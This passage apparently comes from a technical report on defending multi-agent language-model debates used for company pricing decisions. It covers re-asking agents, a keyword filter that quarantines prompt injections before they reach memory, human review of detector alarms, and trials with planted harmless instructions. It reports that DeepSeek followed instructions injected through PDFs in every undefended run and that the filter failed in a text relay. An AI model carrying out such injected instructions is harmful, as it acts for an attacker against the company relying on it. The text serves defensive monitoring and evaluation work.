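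Asking again can mean having each agent revise its answer alone, or running the whole task twice and choosing the better result. When Li and colleagues had each agent revise alone, accuracy was 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than after debate if ties counted as wrong. Much of the gap came from those ties, which a company could pass to a person. Running the task twice leaves the first run undisturbed. In Vasudev and colleagues' question-answering tests, this would have raised success by 7 to 11 points with a perfect judge, more than perfectly timed interventions would have, though a real judge would gain less.

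Quarantining a suspected injection keeps it from reaching more agents. Wang tried a simple form of quarantine, a keyword filter that blocks suspicious text before an agent saves it to memory. In the PDF tests, DeepSeek carried out the injected instruction in all six runs without a defense and in none of the six with the filter. In the text relay, the filter stopped no attacks on DeepSeek or GPT-4o-mini. It also cannot catch an instruction that was in memory before the agents started. Quarantine should therefore cover the suspicious memory record, any copies of it, and the actions that depend on it.

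Having a person review alarms works only if there are few of them. Suppose premature consensus affects 20 of the company's 200 daily debates, and the random forest performs as it did in the experiment. It would catch about 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 65 of the other 180. At five minutes each, those 79 alarms would take more than six hours a day, and only about one in six would be correct. A person could reasonably review only the alarms for large price changes, or only those where the blind answers included a "hold" that later disappeared.

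### A trial to compare the responses

The company can find out which response helps most by copying a debate when an alarm sounds and continuing each copy differently. One copy continues as normal. In the others, the company stops the debate and uses the blind majority, checks an invoice, or hands over to new debaters. Because each response is tested on the same debates, differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison.

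Two copies of each debate should continue without intervention, because language models can give different answers even when nothing has changed. If one copy ends right and the other wrong in 6% of debates, a similar rate of apparent recoveries and disruptions after an intervention could be due to chance. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention, but their formula does not separate this chance variation from the effect of intervening.

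The company should also trigger the same responses at random moments, as often as the real alarm does. If random triggers work as well as the alarm, the responses may be useful, but the detector adds nothing.

Suppose verification corrects a wrong decision in 7% of alarmed debates and turns a right decision into a wrong one in 3%. A trial would need about 490 alarmed debates for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, roughly a week's supply at 79 alarms a day. An independent reviewer would have to judge only the debates in which the two copies reached different decisions, because only those can show which response is better. There would be about 50 of them, or somewhat more if both copies were sometimes wrong in different ways. The company should set the cost of each kind of wrong decision, and of staff time, before it sees the results, and then confirm the winning response on a later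 week's debates.

Injection alarms need a separate trial with harmless planted instructions, because real attacks are too rare. The company would compare holding the email, locking the memory record and doing both, and count how often the test action happens before the response takes effect. It should also run the same responses on clean pages to see how many ordinary notes they delay. The planted instructions should include kinds not used to build the detector, and each run should continue for well over 12 steps after the agent reads the page. Even if none of 60 planted attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 5%.
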